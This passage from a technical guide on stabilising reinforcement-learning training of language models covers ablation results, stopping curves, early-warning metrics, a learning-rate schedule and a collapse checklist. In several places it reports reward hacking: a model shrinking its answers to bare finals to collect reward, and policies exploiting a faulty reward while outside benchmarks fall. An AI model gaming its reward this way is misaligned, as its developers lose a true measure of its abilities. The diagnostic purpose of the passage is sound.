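| Advantage divided by | – | nothing | group's standard deviation | batch's standard deviation | nothing |
| KL penalty | β = 5, per-token average | none | none | none | varies by subject |
| Updates per batch | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | several |
| Maximum delay in updates | – | 8 | – | 8 | – |
| Length of run | 150,000 pairs, one pass | 750 steps | 4,380 steps | up to 7,400 steps | thousands of steps |

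The *JustRL* recipe (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) keeps all settings fixed throughout training. The longest ScaleRL run used larger batches than the table shows.

### Deciding when to stop

Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps and fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the computation used so far, R₀ the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the computation that gives half of the possible gain, and B the steepness. For the standard ScaleRL run, C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. The formula gives 90% of the possible gain after 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000, so the second half of the run adds little. In stable runs, a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well.

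A model can improve on held-out problems like those it was trained on without improving on other tasks. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out pass rate was still rising. The Olmo 3 team therefore chose the final Instruct checkpoint by benchmark average, response length and an informal reading of its answers. The team also found that training only on precise instructions raised scores for following them but lowered those for general chat. Training on a mix of subjects avoided this loss, although the training reward in each subject was lower.

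### What large ablations found

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their study. They first tested changes separately on an 8-billion-parameter model, then removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, with each run taking 16,000 GPU-hours. The table shows the fitted curves for variations on that recipe. Repeated runs suggest that differences of up to 0.02 in the ceiling can be treated as noise.

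| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 768 responses per batch, 16 per prompt | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 512 responses per batch | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 responses per batch | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| 8 responses per prompt | 0.585 | 2,542 |
| 32 responses per prompt | 0.595 | 2,936 |
| Longer responses, up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

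Larger batches and longer responses slow training at first but raise the performance it can eventually reach, so a developer could reject them after a short test.

The effect of a setting also depends on the rest of the recipe. Computing the final layer in 32 bits raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in early tests. In the finished recipe, it made almost no difference for the 8B model but still helped the mixture-of-experts model. Removing any single component left the ceiling within the margin of error and mostly made training less efficient. Khatri and colleagues conclude that the loss, the numerical precision and the way sampling overlaps with training matter most.

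He and colleagues tested how many of the usual training techniques are necessary by training two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics, using ordinary GRPO with a wider upper clipping limit. The first model's average score across nine benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9%, compared with 53.1% for ProRL-V2, which trains the same starting model in nine stages. The second model reached 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for a method that adds partial solutions as hints.

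They estimate that their recipe used about half as much computation as these rivals, assuming the rivals' filters discarded half of their samples. Without this assumption, the amounts are about equal.

In experiments by He and colleagues, two common additions made results worse. A penalty for very long responses lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 55% to 50%, and adding a more lenient answer checker lowered it to 45%. Khatri and colleagues also found that a length penalty worked no better than interrupting long reasoning and asking for an answer. He and colleagues tested only small models on mathematics, and they cannot tell which of their settings made training stable.

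Removing truncated responses from the loss can also backfire. When the Olmo 3 team tried it while training directly from a pretrained model, the batch size varied, which made training less stable. Responses grew longer because the model no longer learned from answers that failed to finish.

### Which measurements give early warning

The average training reward gives poor warning of trouble because it often falls only after other measurements have changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives a rule of thumb that those measurements change 30 to 100 steps earlier. One is the spread of rewards within each group, which can approach zero while the average reward still looks good. For agents that use tools, another early sign is a growing share of outputs that a program cannot parse.

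**Response length** can signal trouble when it rises or falls. Khatri and colleagues, using batches of 768 responses, found that training usually became unstable once 10–15% of responses hit the length limit. In stable runs of the 8B model, the share stayed below 5% for most of training. A sudden shortening can mean that the model has found a shortcut. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers trained a model on a single problem for which bare final answers earned reward. The average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps, and benchmark accuracy fell only after the length did. But shortening can also be healthy. In He and colleagues' first run, responses shrank from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 as accuracy rose.

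**Entropy** is harder to interpret. *What Broke & Why* treats a steady fall from about 0.4 per token towards 0.05 as a warning of diversity collapse. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) instead found that entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed. Suppressing updates likely to raise entropy made those runs more stable, while suppressing updates likely to lower it sped up the collapse. Khatri and colleagues saw almost identical entropy curves for batches of 768 and 2,048, although the larger batches gave much better results. A sudden change in entropy is therefore more informative than its level.

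**The gradient norm**, the size of the update before the learning rate scales it, can also indicate a problem by falling close to zero or by rising late in training. In one run described in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it fell from about 0.15 to 0.003 because all four responses in each group had become nearly identical. The KL penalty then pulled the policy back towards the reference model, but no useful learning followed. Entropy would not have revealed the problem, because it ended at 1.27, about as high as in any earlier round. A rise late in training usually means more noise, because the useful part of the gradient should shrink as the model fits its training problems.

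**Reward on held-out prompts** shows whether learning extends beyond the training problems, but it cannot reveal an exploit if the same faulty reward scores both sets. Before the run with the vanishing gradient, the internal reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over four rounds while scores on outside agent tests collapsed. Developers therefore also need a test that does not use the training reward.

### Lowering the learning rate after a surge in length

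*Beyond Precision* uses response length to decide when to slow training down. Its experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems with one update per batch and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Around step 100, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The 4B run collapsed around step 300, as the gradient norm and the mismatch between the sampling and training engines increased.

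The researchers prove that the gradient error from engine disagreement has an upper limit that grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises the limit ninefold. A lower learning rate helps because, for small steps, expected progress is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the damage from noise is proportional to its square. If one step brings 1 unit of progress and 1.2 units of damage, halving the rate gives 0.5 units of progress and 0.3 units of damage, which turns a net loss into a net gain.

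A constant learning rate of 10⁻⁷ delayed the instability but slowed the early, stable part of training. The researchers therefore keep the initial rate until about 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurs. They then halve it, and halve it again after each further interval of the same length, until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. For the 4B model, the surge came near step 110 and the interval was 204 steps. An interval of 125 steps also kept training stable, but one of 250 only postponed the collapse. For the 8B model, the surge came near step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked better than 100 or 204.

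They also compared the schedule with importance weights on the 4B model. Dropping tokens whose weight exceeded 2 did not prevent a collapse, but adding the schedule did. Capping the weights at 2 alone prevented a collapse, and adding the schedule further improved accuracy and reduced spikes in engine disagreement. Training in FP16, which had kept Qi and colleagues' runs stable, collapsed here without the schedule.

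The factor of 1.8 comes from only two models of the same family, trained on the same data. It also doesn't help when no surge occurs. He et al. kept the learning rate at 10⁻⁶ for more than 4,000 steps without a collapse, but their models already wrote long solutions at the start.

### When the reward suddenly falls

*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* defines a collapse as the reward falling below half its current value within 50 steps and staying there for at least ten. A developer who sees such a drop should pause the run and save its logs. The steps below begin with checks that need no further training.

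1. Rescore saved responses from before the fall with the current reward program. If their scores are now lower, the answer checker, test environment or judge has changed, and the policy may be fine.
2. Read responses from before and after the fall. Many unfinished answers point to the length limit, very short ones to a shortcut in the reward, and unreadable ones to a loss of the required format.
3. Compare the probabilities that the two engines give to recent responses under the same weights. If the gap grew before the reward fell, engine disagreement is the leading suspect. If the gap is normal but the current policy differs greatly from the one that sampled the responses, reduce the delay or the number of updates per batch.
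4. Check the spread of rewards within groups and the gradient norm. If both are near zero, see whether the responses are nearly identical or merely all right or all wrong. Identical responses point to diversity collapse, and varied ones to unsuitable prompts. If the gradient norm rose while the engines still agreed, suspect noise from a small batch or a high learning rate.
5. Look at outside benchmarks from before the fall. If they were already declining while the training reward rose, the policy was probably exploiting the reward, and the restart should begin before that decline.
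6. Restart from a checkpoint that precedes the first warning, with the same data order but different random samples. A second fall at the same batch points to the data. If the run survives, chance probably played a part. Then test one change at a time.

Lowering the learning rate can help in an emergency, but it does little to identify the cause of instability because it reduces both noise and engine disagreement. Restarting without changing anything may not be enough. Several of Khatri and colleagues' GSPO runs diverged midway. Restarting from a stable checkpoint rescued the 8B model, but the larger mixture-of-experts model stayed unstable after repeated restarts.
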